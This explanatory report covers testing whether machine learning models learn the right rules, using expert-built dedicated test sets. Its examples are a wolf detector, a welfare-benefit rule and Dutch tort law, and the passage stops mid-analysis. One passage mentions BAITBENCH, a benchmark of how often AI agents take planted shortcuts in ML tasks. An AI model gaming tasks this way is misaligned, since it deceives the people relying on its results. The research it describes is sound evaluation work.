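# Expert-Designed Tests for Machine Learning Explanations

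## What it means to test a model's reasons

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. People usually judge a model by how many answers it gets right, but a model can be right for reasons that nobody would accept. One remedy is to have subject experts build tests with known answers, so that the quality of the model's reasons can be scored.

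### The wolf detector

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives a well-known example of a model that reaches right answers for bad reasons. The researchers trained a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. They picked the 20 training pictures by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier labelled the animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and a husky otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position. The researchers had deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice.

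Researchers showed 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a machine learning course, ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students said they would trust the classifier in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. The researchers then showed them the same pictures with marks on the patches that had most influenced each prediction. After seeing these, three students trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

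A model's *features* are the pieces of information it receives about a case, such as the pixels of a photograph or the age and savings of someone applying for a benefit. The *label* is the correct answer attached to the case ("wolf", "eligible"). Developers usually split their labelled cases at random into *training data*, from which the model learns its rule, and *test data*, which they hold back to measure how often the model is right on new cases. Accuracy is the share of right answers. Many models are *neural networks*, which consist of layers of simple units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs, apply a simple function to it and pass on the result. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the labels. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and it can rarely be read from the weights.

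The problem starts with the random split, which makes the test data resemble the training data in every respect, including accidental patterns. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate this with pictures of stars and moons. In their training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could sort these pictures correctly in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three rules work equally well on test pictures from the same source, so no one can tell from the test score which one a network has learned. The network in the demonstration had learned position, and its performance fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule like this a shortcut. Mucsányi,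 Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, similarly distinguish between the "what" of a prediction and the "how", and warn that inputs and labels alone may not be enough to determine the how.

A model with higher test accuracy can even do worse on other data. Ribeiro and colleagues also had a text classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It scored 94.0% on test data but 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects, where random guessing would get 50%. The team then deleted by hand many of the features that do not carry over to other texts, and the resulting version scored 88.6% on the test data and 69.0% on the web pages.

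The wolf detector was a tiny system whose failure was staged, but much larger systems show something similar without anyone having planted it. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a panel of openly available models on multiple-choice medical questions with images. Average accuracy was 62.63% with the images and 53.96% without them. *The Illusion of Readiness*, a 2025 stress test of leading models such as GPT-5, also found that they often guess correctly without the image. Accuracy on such questions is therefore poor evidence that the models use the images, although, as Wang and colleagues point out, these results don't mean that they never do.

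### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Testing a model's reasons can mean checking at least three things: whether the model has learned the right rule, whether an explanation of its output accurately describes what the model did, and whether that explanation matches the reasoning of experts in the field.

Whether the model has learned the right rule is a question about the model itself, and it can be answered without an explanation. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), who work on AI and law, use *rationale* to mean the knowledge that can justify a decision, such as the rule applied. They borrow their test for it from software engineering. A programmer who writes a function that adds 20% sales tax also writes a *unit test*, which feeds the function 100 and raises an alarm if the result is not 120. Each unit test checks one small part of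 a program against an answer known beforehand. The equivalent for a model is a *dedicated test set*, a batch of cases that the model can answer correctly only if it has learned one chosen part of the rule. The known answers are the *answer key*. For the wolf detector, the batch might hold equal numbers of wolves and huskies, half of each on snow and half on grass. A model that relies only on snow would get half of them right. With such tests, Steging and colleagues found neural networks that scored above 99% on ordinary test data but had only partly learned an age condition in a welfare rule.

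The other two questions are about explanations. An *explanation* is any account of why a model gave an output, such as highlighted evidence, importance scores, or written reasoning. One common kind, *feature attribution*, scores each input feature by its influence on the output, so a text of *n* words gets *n* scores. A method of this sort produced the marked patches in the husky study. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects what the model relied on, from its *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find it. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will take it for the model's real reasons.

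Written reasons raise the same worry. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave 150 medical exam questions to six language models (programs that generate text) and had each model name the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then deleted those concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. This figure probably understates how often the models used the concepts they named, because a case description often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and removing one may not change the answer even if the model used it. Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every measure is indirect. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, found that training a model to do better on one such measure did not reliably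 improve it on others, and considers the problem still open.

A layperson and a cardiologist will find different reasons plausible, so *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You et al., 2025) uses a narrower notion, *expert alignment*: the degree to which an explanation's claims match what specialists in the field consider relevant. In its example, two models both correctly predict a high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One explanation cites the patient's age, 37, and visible distress. Only the other cites signs that clinicians would look at: a temperature of 102°F, a raised heart rate and a positive result on a standard clinical checklist.

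The wolf detector example is enough to distinguish all three questions. Suppose the detector correctly labels a wolf on snow, and one explanation highlights the snow while another highlights the animal's ears and muzzle.

| Explanation | Has the model learned the right rule? | Is the explanation faithful? | Would a zoologist approve of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow highlighted | No | Yes | No |
| Ears and muzzle highlighted | No | No | Yes |

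The answer "wolf" is correct in both rows. Ranking explanations by the zoologist's approval would favour the one that doesn't show the model's defect over the faithful one, which looks bad, as it should, because it shows the defect.

Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) report something similar for real court cases in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*. They trained a model to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and used two methods to extract the passages behind each prediction. (They call these passages "rationales", a different use of the word from the one above.) The better method scored 0.61 and 0.78 on two automatic measures of faithfulness, while passages chosen at random scored 0.25 and 0.45. A legal expert then read the passages this method had extracted from ten cases, and judged that in seven of them the passages neither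 supported the finding of a violation nor sufficed for one. Many of the extracts were fragments like "stated that, based".

The model may really rely on scraps of the input, in which case the explanations were faithful and the model is the problem. Or the faithfulness measures may score the explanations too highly; a third measure in the same study did not rank that method first. We cannot tell which is true from the expert's verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Such a reader is rating plausibility, even if the questionnaire calls it something else.

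Comparing explanations with a known answer can partly solve this problem. DFKI, a German AI research centre, separates two cases in its guide to evaluating explanations. If researchers generated the data from a single fixed rule, comparing an explanation with that rule can test faithfulness. If people marked the parts of the input they thought important, the comparison tests plausibility. The first comparison assumes that a model with accurate predictions has learned the rule the researchers put in, which the wolf detector had not done. A faithful explanation of such a model would differ from the rule and score poorly, so it makes sense to check that the model has learned the rule before grading explanations against it.

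### Experts, lay people or nobody

The comparison between expert tests and automatic ones goes back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). The paper criticized the field for judging explanations by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it", and divided evaluation into three kinds.

In *application-grounded* evaluation, experts do the real task or a shortened version of it. For example, to test a diagnostic system's explanations, a researcher has doctors use them while diagnosing patients and checks whether the doctors catch more errors. The baseline is how much explanations written by other people help with the same task. This kind of evaluation gives the strongest evidence because it measures how well the system serves its purpose, but it is also the most expensive. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of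 explanation methods for language models, notes that researchers in that field rarely do it because it is slow and specific to one application.

*Human-grounded* evaluation uses lay people and simpler tasks. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or work out what would have to change to alter the output. Lay people are cheaper and easier to find than experts. They can assess the general quality of an explanation, but not whether a doctor or a lawyer should accept it.

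*Functionally-grounded* evaluation involves no people. A computer calculates some formal property, such as how few features a model uses, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most suitable once experiments with people had shown that the property is a good proxy. They considered it an open question which proxies are good enough for which real applications. The same question applies to every *automatic score*, meaning a measure of an explanation that a computer calculates without any expert's judgment of the case.

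Some later arrangements don't fit neatly into any of these kinds. A dedicated test set needs an expert during design but nobody when it runs. A *language-model judge*, a language model that grades another model's output, works without people, but the case for trusting it depends on how well it agrees with them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used such judges. Across 13 that reported a rate of agreement with experts, the median was 83% and the range 66% to 96%. These figures depend heavily on what counts as agreement. In one study the judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Judges may also favour longer answers, the first answer in a pair, fluent but weak reasoning, and the output of related models.

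### Where the expert comes in

"Expert-designed" is therefore a loose label. An expert can do four separate jobs in a test, and researchers who have built tests in law, finance, medicine and science differ in which jobs they give to experts and which to a program.

- **Choosing what to test.** Somebody has to suspect the snow before anyone can build a test for it. Doshi-Velez and Kim observed that it may be impossible to list every unit test that a semi-autonomous car would need, and the same limit applies here: a test set covers only the failures that someone thought of.
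- **Writing the cases.** An expert can compose them by hand, or a program can produce them and an expert check the result. Wang and colleagues had a language model reword answer options that gave the solution away. Reviewers looked at a sample of 150 and found 142 medically valid.
- **Supplying the answer key.** Where a statute spells out its conditions, a program can work out the correct outcome of every case. Where it takes judgment to say what matters, a person has to supply the key. In the human rights study one legal expert read the facts of each case and marked the passages that supported the outcome.
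- **Grading the outputs.** This is the job that comes back with every new model and every new explanation. A second expert in the same study graded 30 sets of passages, three for each of ten cases. Namazov and colleagues stopped at ten because the expert work had already cost thousands of euros. Havaldar and colleagues avoid the recurring bill by having specialists agree on criteria once, after which a language model does the grading.

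## A welfare-benefit rule that neural networks only partly learned

The welfare rule that Steging and colleagues used, whose age condition networks only half learned, dates from 1993. At that time, building a program to decide legal cases required an expert to analyse the law and a great deal of skilled labour, whereas a neural network seemed to need only a set of decided cases. Critics objected that a network gives verdicts without reasons, which matters more in law than in speech recognition, where a correct answer is enough. Some supporters replied that one could find the reasons by examining the trained network.

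Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, tested that reply on a welfare benefit he had made up. He pointed out that if nobody fully understands an area of law, nobody can judge whether the reasons found in a network are the right ones. With an invented rule, the experimenter knows all the right reasons and can check the network's against them.

### The rule and the applicants

The benefit helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. Steging and colleagues wrote its rule in logical notation, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

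| Condition | In words | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Of pensionable age: 60 for a woman, 65 for a man | (female ∧ age ≥ 60) ∨ (male ∧ age ≥ 65) |
| C2 | Paid contributions in at least four of the last five years | at least 4 of Con1, Con2, Con3, Con4, Con5 |
| C3 | Is the patient's spouse | spouse |
| C4 | Is not absent from the UK | ¬absent |
| C5 | Has less than £3,000 in capital | ¬(resources ≥ 3000) |
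| C6 | Lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, and 50 miles or more if an out-patient | (in ∧ distance < 50) ∨ (out ∧ distance ≥ 50) |

An applicant must meet all of them: Eligible ⇔ C1 ∧ C2 ∧ C3 ∧ C4 ∧ C5 ∧ C6.

The conditions use twelve features. Steging (2022), in *Responsible AI*, a talk at Imperial College London, showed one applicant's record: an 84-year-old woman who missed one of her five contributions, is the patient's spouse, is not absent from the UK, has £1,569 and lives 74 miles from the hospital, where the patient is an out-patient. She meets every condition, so her label is "true". Bench-Capon added 52 noise features, which don't affect the outcome, to see whether they would mislead the network, bringing the total to 64 inputs.

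The conditions differ in kind by design, and *Arguments, rules and cases in law*, a later description of the data, ranks them by expected difficulty. C3 and C4 rank as the easiest because each depends on a single yes-or-no value. The capital limit, the number of contributions, and age, where the limit depends on gender, come next. Distance ranks as the hardest because living far away helps the spouse of an out-patient but disqualifies the spouse of an in-patient, so a network learns almost nothing from distance or patient type alone.

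A computer program generated the applicants. Half were eligible, with random values inside the limits. Of the other half, the program made one sixth fail on age, one sixth on contributions, and so on through the six conditions. It drew their remaining features at random from the full range, so an applicant picked to fail on age usually failed other conditions too. Steging and colleagues put the average at 4.1 failed conditions per refused applicant, and call this *type A* data. In *type B* data, each refused applicant fails exactly one condition.

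### How to score 99% with four conditions out of six

Bench-Capon trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (layers of units between the input and the output), on 2,400 type A cases. On 2,000 new type A cases, the networks scored 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75%, which he thought might be acceptable even in a legal application.

Bench-Capon then tested how the networks used age. He built cases in which every applicant met the other five conditions and ages ran from 0 to 100 in steps of five, for both men and women. A network that had learned the rule would output 0 (refuse) for women under 60 and men under 65, and 1 (pay) for everyone else. The networks with one and two hidden layers gave an output close to 1 at every age, so they would have paid the pensioner's benefit even to children. The network with three hidden layers responded to age, but it switched from refusing to paying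 at far too young an age, and the switch came 15 years apart for women and men instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three. When he varied distance and patient status in the same way, all three networks gave an output close to 1 throughout.

The networks had treated two of the six conditions as always satisfied, and Bench-Capon showed why this barely reduced their accuracy. Suppose a network has learned the other four conditions perfectly and is tested on 2,400 type A cases. It approves all 1,200 eligible applicants and rejects the 800 whom the program made to fail one of those four conditions. The remaining 400 fail one of the two ignored conditions, age or distance. Their values for the other four are random, and if a random value fails half the time, the chance of meeting all four is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. The network therefore wrongly approves 25 of the 400 and correctly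 rejects 375, but only because they also fail at least one of the four conditions it learned. It gets 2,375 of the 2,400 cases right, or about 98.95%.

In Type B cases, an applicant who fails on age meets every other condition, so the network can no longer reject them for another reason. The same three networks scored 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33% on these cases. A network that applied four of the six conditions perfectly would have scored 83.3% (the eligible half, plus four sixths of the rest), so these networks must have been making other mistakes as well.

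Bench-Capon also tried to read the rule out of a network. He trained one in reverse, with the decision as its input and the 64 features as its outputs, and ranked the features by how far their values moved from a neutral 0.5. Ten of the twelve relevant features came in the top twelve. Two noise features ranked above gender, however, and distance and patient status didn't make the list at all. He could see what was missing only because he had written the rule himself. (Modern attribution methods, which Steging and colleagues later tried on the same task, can also wrongly suggest that a network's reasons are sound.)

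### Two tests that hold everything else true

Bench-Capon presented the 1993 age results as a graph, without a score, and didn't say exactly how he had built the cases behind it. Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 and turned the idea into two dedicated test sets, and later into a general method.

In the *Age-Gender* set, every applicant meets C2 to C6, so age and gender alone decide the outcome. The set has 40,000 cases, 1,000 for each combination of gender and age, with 20 ages in multiples of five from 5 to 100. Women qualify at nine of these ages (60 to 100) and men at eight (65 to 100), so 17 of the 40 combinations, or 42.5%, are eligible. A model that classifies everyone as eligible would therefore score 42.5% on this test, and one that classifies everyone as ineligible would score 57.5%.

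The *Patient-Distance* set works the same way. Every applicant in it meets C1 to C5, and only distance and patient status vary. Exactly half the applicants are eligible, so a model that grants everyone the benefit scores 50%.

The new networks had the same layout as the old ones, with 12 units in the hidden layer of the simplest. Steging and colleagues had to choose many other settings themselves, because the 1993 paper doesn't give them. They generated the data, trained the networks and tested them 50 times over, and reported the averages. They also repeated everything with 50,000 training cases, in case 2,400 had just been too few. The network with one hidden layer got the following percentages right:

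| Training data | Type A test | Type B test | Age-Gender | Patient-Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 type A cases | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| 50,000 type A cases | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| 2,400 type B cases | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.40 | 85.77 |
| 50,000 type B cases | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

The first row closely matches the 1993 results. The Patient-Distance score of 50.05% had a standard deviation of only 0.09 points between runs, so the network did almost exactly as well as a model that pays everybody. On Age-Gender, the network scored 52.14%, which is better than paying everybody but worse than refusing everybody. If all the network's mistakes were payments to people who were too young, it refused only about 4 of the 23 combinations it should have refused.

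Neither more type A training data nor extra layers solved the problem. With 50,000 type A training cases, the network got one in 500 cases wrong on the type A test, but about four in ten wrong on the Age-Gender test. The highest Age-Gender score from type A training was 65.04%, reached by a network with two hidden layers and 50,000 training cases.

### What the training data left out

To learn the age condition, a network needs examples of people who are disqualified only by their age, and Type A data contain very few. Neither Bench-Capon nor Steging and colleagues say how many, so the estimate below is this report's own, based on the ranges from which Steging and colleagues drew their features.

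Of the 2,400 training cases, 1,200 are refusals, and the program made 200 of those fail on age. Only these 200 can fail on age alone, since every other refused applicant fails on the condition picked for them. To fail on age alone, a person must meet the other five conditions by chance:

- **Contributions:** five yes-or-no values can come out in 32 ways, and 6 of those have at least four contributions paid, so the chance is 6/32.
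- **Spouse:** 1/2.
- **Not absent:** 1/2.
- **Capital:** the amounts run from £0 to £10,000 and the limit is £3,000, so the chance is about 0.30.
- **Distance:** about 1/2, whichever type of patient it is.

Multiplying these gives 200 × 6/32 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 0.30 × 1/2 ≈ 1.4, so a typical training set of 2,400 cases contains one or two people whose refusal only age can explain. The same calculation gives about one person whose refusal only distance can explain. In 50,000 cases, the numbers are about 29 for age and 22 for distance. As a check, these ranges imply that a refused applicant fails 4.0 conditions on average, close to the reported 4.1.

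The ranges also show that Bench-Capon's 98.95% was, if anything, too low for data like these. He assumed that a random value fails a condition half the time, but random applicants fail on contributions and capital more often. With the 2021 ranges, a network that knew only the other four conditions would wrongly accept fewer than 6 of the 400 people who fail on age or distance, and would score about 99.77%. The network trained on 50,000 type A cases scored 99.80%, so its accuracy is hardly evidence that it had learned more than four conditions.

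A simpler version of the task supports this account. Steging and colleagues reduced the rule to age and distance, removed the noise features and trained on 50,000 type A cases. The network with one hidden layer scored 99.68% on Age-Gender and 97.75% on Patient-Distance, so a network of this kind can learn both conditions. With only two conditions, about a quarter of the refused applicants fail on age alone, over 6,000 people instead of 29. Removing the noise features may also have helped, though they had made little difference in 1993.

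Researchers still use type A data to compare methods. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) measures accuracy on a public file of 2,000 type A cases and explicitly excludes a thorough evaluation of the rationale from its scope. That choice is legitimate, but a method could rank near the top of such a comparison without having learned the age or distance condition.

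### Retraining on people who fail only once

If the networks saw too few cases that fail on age or distance alone, training them on more might help. Bench-Capon retrained his networks on data like the type B set, whose 2,400 cases include 200 people who fail on age alone and 200 who fail on distance alone. The network with three hidden layers never got much above 80%. The other two kept their accuracy on type A cases (99.25% and 99.00%) and reached 97.91% and 98.08% on type B cases. The age gap between men and women was now the correct five years, but women qualified from 45 and men from 50, both 15 years too early. The distance threshold was 40 miles instead of 50.

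In the replication, the same change raised the one-layer network's score from 52.14% to 86.40% on Age-Gender and from 50.05% to 85.77% on Patient-Distance, but lowered its accuracy on type A cases from 98.97% to 96.13%. Anyone who chose between the two networks by their type A score would have picked the one that ignores distance. With 50,000 training cases, type A accuracy drops only from 99.80% to 99.64%, and scores on both dedicated tests are above 97%.

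A score of 86.40% on the Age-Gender set still allows a large error in the age limit. Bench-Capon's retrained network, with its limits of 45 and 50, would be wrong at three ages for each sex, or 6 of the set's 40 combinations, and would therefore score 85%. The replicated network may therefore have classified people as eligible when they were more than ten years too young.

Even very high scores on this test need careful interpretation. A network that applied a limit of 60 to everybody would be wrong only for men of exactly 60, which is one combination in 40, so it would score 97.5% without using gender at all. A graph of output against age is more informative than the score. Steging and colleagues plotted this graph for their networks with three hidden layers. After training on 50,000 type B cases, the output does switch at 60 for women and 65 for men.

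Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (2023), made this sort of repair a regular step after the tests. They applied it to the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Legal experts had expressed this law as 32 yes-or-no facts that decide five issues, all of which must hold for there to be a violation. The researchers generated artificial cases from this structure and measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, scaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. A network trained on 5,000 ordinary cases averaged 99.49 on an ordinary test, but 93.09 and 94.94 on dedicated tests of the two most complex issues.

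They then retrained on 5,000 cases in which every non-violation failed on exactly one issue. The two weak scores rose to 98.34 and 99.08, and the ordinary score rose to 99.90, so the repair doesn't always reduce accuracy. It helped most when there was little training data, but it also helped when some of the facts in the training cases were wrong, up to an error rate of about 30%.

### Asking an expert only about the difficult cases

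Only someone who already knows every condition can make type B data. Bench-Capon observed that this gives up much of what made neural networks attractive, the prospect of an answer without skill or effort. In *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law*, Možina, Žabkar and colleagues (2006) asked less of the expert. They modified CN2, a program that learns readable if-then rules, so that an expert could attach a reason to a single case. If the expert explains that a bank gave Mrs Brown credit because she is rich, at least one learned rule must cover her case and include being rich as a condition. The expert doesn't have to say whether wealth matters for anybody else.

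Bench-Capon and his co-authors tried this on 2,400 type A cases, using 70% for learning and 30% for testing. Bench-Capon knew the rule behind the data, but the colleagues who ran the learning did not. Without any help, the program produced six rules that were right 99% of the time. Five were good, such as refusing anyone aged 59 or under. The sixth refused everyone over 89, a condition the benefit does not have. Only one rule dealt with contributions, and none dealt with distance.

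The researchers then looked for the case that gave the program most trouble. They split the learning cases at random ten times, trained on one part and checked on the other, and took the case that the program most often got wrong. The expert explained that case, the program learned its rules again, and the search started over. Four of the explanations concerned contributions. One pointed out that an applicant lived too far away for an in-patient's spouse, and once the program had it, a distance rule appeared and the rule about people over 89 went away. Another explanation, that an applicant lived too close for an out-patient's spouse, produced the matching rule. (Možina and colleagues give the total as seven, but the rounds they describe contain six explanations, and *Arguments, rules and cases in law* also says six.)

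After that, the program made no more mistakes in the internal checks. Its eleven rules decided 719 of the 720 test cases correctly. Its distance limit was 735, slightly below the 750 used in these data. The one case it got wrong was a man of 84 who had missed two contributions in a combination that none of the rules covered.

Writing six short explanations takes little work compared with writing out a whole rule, and in law the explanations may already exist, since officials usually record some reason for a decision. *Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning*, by Možina, Guid and colleagues, presents the method as a solution to the old difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts. The explanations also made the program more robust to errors in the learning cases. Officials get many real benefit decisions wrong, so the 2006 team gave 20% of the learning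 cases a random label. Accuracy was then 92.0% with the explanations and 88.7% without them.

But the program never learned that gender matters. Its final rules exclude anyone aged 59 or under and don't mention gender, so a man of 62 who met the other conditions would get the benefit. The learning data contained no such man, because every male applicant between 60 and 65 also failed on something else. This is to be expected with type A data, since by the estimate above only about one in twenty sets of 2,400 cases would contain a man of 60 to 64 who failed only on age. The program therefore made no mistakes about gender, and no case about gender reached the expert. The Age-Gender set, by contrast, contains 1,000 men of exactly 60 who meet every other condition, because the builder of a dedicated test starts from the rule rather than from a model's errors.

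### Are the tests still independent after the repair?

A test loses some of its value once its results have shaped the training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that measures how often AI agents take planted shortcuts in machine learning tasks, describes three ways a test can leak into a model. The training and test data may contain cases from a common source, test cases may be near-duplicates of training cases, or developers may repeatedly check the same held-back test and adjust the model to its results.

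The program generates new welfare cases for every run, and the 52 random noise features make an exact repeat practically impossible, so plain copying is not a concern. Type B data also treat all six conditions alike, so they were not designed just to help networks pass the two dedicated tests. The correct answers come from the written rule, so retraining cannot change them.

Near-duplication is harder to dismiss. Applicants who fail on age in the type B data meet the other five conditions, and so does everybody in the Age-Gender set. Before the retraining, the network had hardly ever seen such applicants. Afterwards the Age-Gender set is closer to an ordinary test, with the same kind of people as the training data. The 86.40% is still a fair measure of how well the network applies the age condition to these people, but it is a weaker guide to how the network would treat a kind of applicant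 that nobody thought to include. The 2023 study of Article 6 has the same weakness, since its researchers used the same tests before and after the repair, and both the tests and the new training data are built around cases where one issue fails at a time.

A single round of repair probably does little harm, but repeated rounds, each tuned to the previous scores, would be the third kind of leak. Keeping some tests out of the repair is a sensible precaution. For the welfare rule, one such test could use women of 59 and men of 64, since a test in five-year steps gives the same results whether the limit is 60 or 56. Another could use people who fail exactly two conditions.

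How much this matters in practice depends on who applies for the benefit. Bench-Capon thought that people with no chance of qualifying would seldom claim, so real refusals might look more like type B data, with one or two failed conditions and values close to the limits. He didn't consider the argument conclusive, because it assumes that claimants have some idea of the rules. A high test score doesn't show which kind of data one has either, since his one-layer network scored 99.25% on type A cases whether he had trained it on type A or type B.

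## Dutch tort law: one test set for each legal condition

Bench-Capon invented the welfare benefit so that he would know the reason behind every decision. In 2021, Steging and colleagues tried the same kind of test on a real statute, the part of the Dutch civil code that decides when people must pay for damage they have caused. They also wrote the procedure down as a general method with three steps:

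1. Measure the model's accuracy on ordinary test data, and continue if it is high enough.
2. Use expert knowledge of the field to design dedicated test sets, each aimed at one selected part of the rule.
3. Score the model on those sets.

The first step assumes that a model's reasons matter only once its answers are good enough for the application. In the third step, the researchers look at the model's outputs as well as its accuracy. The method needs only the model's answers, so it works on any kind of model.

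The expert takes part in the second step, so Steging and colleagues call the method a "quantitative human-in-the-loop solution for rationale evaluation", although the expert does not run the tests. They admit that the method "does not currently specify how the dedicated test sets are constructed". This is a large gap, because somebody still has to divide the rule into parts, decide which parts to test, and find cases in which one part alone determines the outcome. For tort law, they could do this from a formula.

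### Ten facts and 1,024 cases

Under article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code, a person who commits an unlawful act must repair the resulting damage if the act is *imputable* to them. An act is imputable if it results from the person's fault, or from something for which the law or common opinion holds them answerable. An act is unlawful if it violates somebody's right, a statutory duty, or unwritten law about proper social conduct, unless it is justified. Article 6:163 removes the duty to repair the damage if the violated norm was not meant to protect against the kind of damage suffered.

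In *Rules, Cases and Arguments in Artificial Intelligence and Law*, Zheng and Verheij give the example of John, who clumsily knocks over Mary's antique vase while visiting her. Mary has suffered damage, John's act caused it, the act violated her property right, and he was at fault, so he owes her 900 euros.

Steging and colleagues express the two articles as five conditions on ten yes-or-no features:

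| Condition | In words | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | The act caused the damage | cau |
| c2 | The act is imputable through fault, law or common opinion | ift ∨ ila ∨ ico |
| c3 | The act violated unwritten law, or it violated a statutory duty or a right without justification | vun ∨ (vst ∧ ¬jus) ∨ (vrt ∧ ¬jus) |
| c4 | Somebody suffered damage | dmg |
| c5 | The act did not violate a statutory duty that had some other purpose | ¬(vst ∧ ¬prp) |

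There is a duty to repair the damage if all five conditions hold. Ten yes-or-no features allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases, so a program can list every case with its correct outcome, which was impossible for the welfare benefit. This duty arises in 112 cases, or 10.94%.

### Counting the test cases

Steging and colleagues built separate test sets for two of the five conditions, imputability and unlawfulness. In each set, the features of the tested condition vary while the other four conditions always hold.

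The imputability set varies the three grounds for imputing an act, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Damage and causation must both be "yes". The remaining five features (vun, vst, vrt, jus and prp) have 32 combinations, eight of which fail c5 because they include a statutory duty with the wrong purpose. The act is unlawful in 16 of the other 24, so the set has 8 × 16 = 128 cases. One of the eight combinations of grounds contains no ground at all, so the act is not imputable in 16 cases. The correct answer to the other 112 is "yes".

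In the unlawfulness set, the act must be imputable, which it is in 7 of the 8 combinations, and the five features can take any of the 24 combinations that satisfy c5. This gives 7 × 24 = 168 cases, of which 112 are unlawful and 56 lawful. Both sets contain the same 112 "yes" cases, because no other "yes" cases exist.

These counts match the sizes that Steging and colleagues report, but their text swaps the names of two conditions, calling c2 unlawfulness and c3 imputability. Zheng and Verheij's list of abbreviations shows that ift, ila and ico in c2 are the three ways of imputing an act. If the imputability set varied the features of c3, it would also have 168 cases instead of 128. The text attributes the small size of the imputability set to a feature that c3 and c5 share, but that feature restricts the unlawfulness set. Steging used the right names in his 2022 talk, but *Arguments, rules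 and cases in law*, which describes the public version of the data, swaps them again.

The mistake does not affect the results, because the sizes and proportions of the sets match their legal names. It can be found by multiplying two small numbers. But anyone who rebuilt the imputability test from the written description would vary the wrong features and measure the wrong condition, and the program would run without an error message. A dedicated test depends on a correct specification, and people can make mistakes when they write one.

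### What the networks learned from 500 cases

Steging and colleagues trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers, and repeated the whole process 50 times. With 5,000 training cases, the networks with one and two layers scored 100% on every test and the third came close. This shows that such networks can represent the rule, but 5,000 cases drawn from 1,024 possibilities cover nearly everything, and, as the researchers point out, a lookup table would then do just as well. The more realistic experiment used 500 training cases, half of them with a duty to pay. The average scores, in percent, were:

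| Model | Ordinary test | All 1,024 cases | Unlawfulness | Imputability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 98.45 | 97.24 | 92.80 | 91.22 |
| Two hidden layers | 99.03 | 98.27 | 95.71 | 94.38 |
| Three hidden layers | 98.23 | 96.83 | 92.96 | 91.45 |
| Always answers "yes" | 50.00 | 10.94 | 66.67 | 87.50 |

The score of 91% on imputability is only 3.5 percentage points above the 87.5% that a model would get by predicting that damages are owed in every case (last row).

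This weakness barely lowers scores on the ordinary test, for much the same reason as in the welfare experiment. Among the 912 cases without a duty to pay, only 16 fail on imputability alone. A network that ignored imputability and applied the other four conditions perfectly would get only those 16 wrong. Cases without a duty to pay make up half of the ordinary test, so this network would score about 99.1%, slightly better than any of the three real networks.

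The training data also contained few such cases. Steging and colleagues report that the 500 training cases covered 35.35% of the 1,024 possible cases, or 362. This equals all 112 "yes" cases plus 250 different "no" cases, so the 500 presumably consisted of these, with the "yes" cases repeated. If so, a typical training set held only four or five of the 16 cases that fail on imputability alone, and about 15 of the 56 that fail on unlawfulness alone.

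### Two tables that disagree

Besides the accuracies, the paper gives the average output of the three-layer networks over the 50 runs, where 1 means that the person must pay and 0 means that they need not. The average was correctly 1 where the act was imputable or unlawful. It was 0.875 where the act was not imputable and 0.018 where it was lawful. Steging and colleagues conclude that the network wrongly imputed the act in 87.5% of the non-imputable cases, and so largely ignored imputability.

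The accuracies lead to different figures. An accuracy of 91.45% on 128 cases means about 10.9 mistakes, and 92.96% on 168 cases means about 11.8. If the networks made mistakes only where the correct answer was "no", they would have got 68% of the 16 non-imputable cases and 21% of the 56 lawful cases wrong.

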